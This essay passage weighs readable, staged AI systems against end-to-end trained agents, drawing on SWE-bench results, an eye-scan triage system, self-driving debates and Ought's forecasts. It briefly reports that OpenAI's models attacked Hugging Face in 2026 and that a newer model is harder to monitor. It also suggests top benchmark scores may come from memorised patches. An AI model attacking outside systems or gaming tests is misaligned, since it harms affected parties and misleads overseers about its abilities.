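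Adding some structure to a free agent can still help. *XFlow* (2026) turns rules such as "run the relevant tests" into a protocol that the system executes, because a model may not follow the same rules in a prompt. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4 to 79.8 per cent, a gain of twelve problems. This result suggests that enforcing a few steps need not reduce capability, though the agent's decisions between those steps are still unconstrained.

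The top scores don't show how large the gap is now. A table compiled by Steel.dev in 2026 lists Claude Mythos at 93.9 per cent, far above the best workflow of 2025, but the models are a generation or more apart, and Epoch AI finds that the scaffold affects the result as much as the model's ability does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the test is also increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems in training. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that reject working solutions. These faulty problems are about 16 per cent of the whole set, so a system that scores 93.9 per cent must have passed many of them anyway, perhaps by remembering the expected patch. OpenAI recommended a successor,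 SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too.

Fixed workflows seem to have reduced capability little, if at all, when models were weak, and developers seem to have put most of their effort into agents since then. A current model in a well-built workflow might do better than the old results suggest if it had the same budget as a free agent and the test were sound.

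### Readable stages in eye scans and driving

The clearest success for readable stages is a system that decides how urgently a patient needs to see an eye specialist, which De Fauw and colleagues at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built in 2018. One neural network turned a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map that labelled each point as a type of tissue, fluid or scanning fault. A second network used only this map to recommend urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation. The system's recommendations were wrong for 5.5 per cent of 997 patients, about the same error rate as the best two of eight experts working from the scans alone.

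The map also made the system easier to repair. When the researchers tried scans from a different machine, 46.6 per cent of the recommendations were wrong. They retrained only the first network, using 152 more labelled scans, and the error rate on the new machine fell to 3.4 per cent. An end-to-end network would not have separated reading the scan from judging the disease. Even so, matching experts is an easier standard than matching the best end-to-end network. Doctors already knew which tissues mattered, and no comparable map exists for "moderate risk of bias".

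The question is less settled in driving, where companies disagree about whether to keep separate stages. A traditional self-driving system has stages that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and engineers can inspect what passes between them. In 2024, Tesla announced in the release notes for version 12 of its driving software that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Wayve, a British company, argues that hand-designed stages discard information the planner could use, and that nobody can write rules for every street. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, replies that a network trained to imitate people also learns their common faults, such as rolling through stop signs, and that separate components are easier to verify.

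Public tests support parts of both arguments. In 2023, Hu and colleagues trained a system called UniAD as one piece but kept its detection, prediction and planning outputs visible, and it planned better with the intermediate tasks than without them. But they scored its plans against recorded drives, and other researchers soon showed that a small network given little more than the car's own motion could score about as well. The same year, Dauner and colleagues found that a planner with hand-written rules beat learned planners at controlling a simulated car, while learned planners were better at predicting what a human driver had done. Every planner in that test started from a readable list of nearby objects, so the result covers only the planning stage. The companies' road records can't supply the missing figure either, because their vehicles differ in sensors, maps and routes as well as software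 design.

### What competition rewards

Ought expected this pressure in *The spectrum* (2022), which describes how a developer might start by breaking a task into meaningful components, track one overall score, and then adjust every component to raise it. The score improves, but the components gradually lose their separate meanings. Image recognition and language processing had already made this shift, and their older structured systems could no longer compete. Ought did not predict that outcome training would win everywhere, and called it "up in the air" which tasks it would win.

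Ought also imagined a defence in which one part of a readable system might propose a change that raises the score but makes the parts' roles less clear, and another part would reject it for that reason. It conceded that this would protect only individual systems, and only if people could draw a fairly sharp line between parts with clear roles and parts without them.

The forecast of strong pressure has held up well. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model kept improving as the company used more computing for reinforcement learning, and much of the recent progress in agents came from the same kind of training. Even Yang and colleagues' workflow learned only from test results, with no reward for good intermediate steps. But its two roles were rewarded separately. The part that repaired faults was rewarded when its patch passed the tests, and the part that wrote tests was rewarded when its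 test failed before the correct repair and passed after it. This is closer to Ought's preferred future, in which each component improves at its own job, than to a single score for the whole system. It works only where a computer can check the result of each job.

Ought also thought that trouble with early systems would persuade people to switch to readable ones for the most important uses, if good ones existed by then. The events of 2026 only partly support this. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI wrote stricter rules for its training runs, but it also released Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

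How much competition matters depends on who pays for a mistake. Suppose the readable review costs the hospital $100 more than a single call, mostly in the pharmacist's time, and lowers the chance of a harmful recommendation from 3 to 2 per cent. The review is worth buying if a harmful recommendation costs more than $10,000, as it probably does for a dosing policy. A software company that accepts a thousand patches a day would pay $100,000 a day for the same protection, and its tests already catch many of the faults.

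The hospital also has to know that the improvement is real. It would need nearly 4,000 reviews of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 3 to 2 per cent, but the price appears on the first invoice. A supplier that spends money on readable steps may therefore lose the sale to one that doesn't, even if the buyer would gladly have paid for the extra safety.

A less visible danger is that a supplier keeps the hundred calls but trains them all on the final recommendation, which could change what "moderate" means without changing how the file looks. The committee can use the contract to require the supplier to disclose which calls it has trained on final results, and to have the pharmacist redo a sample of bias ratings after every update without seeing the model's answers.
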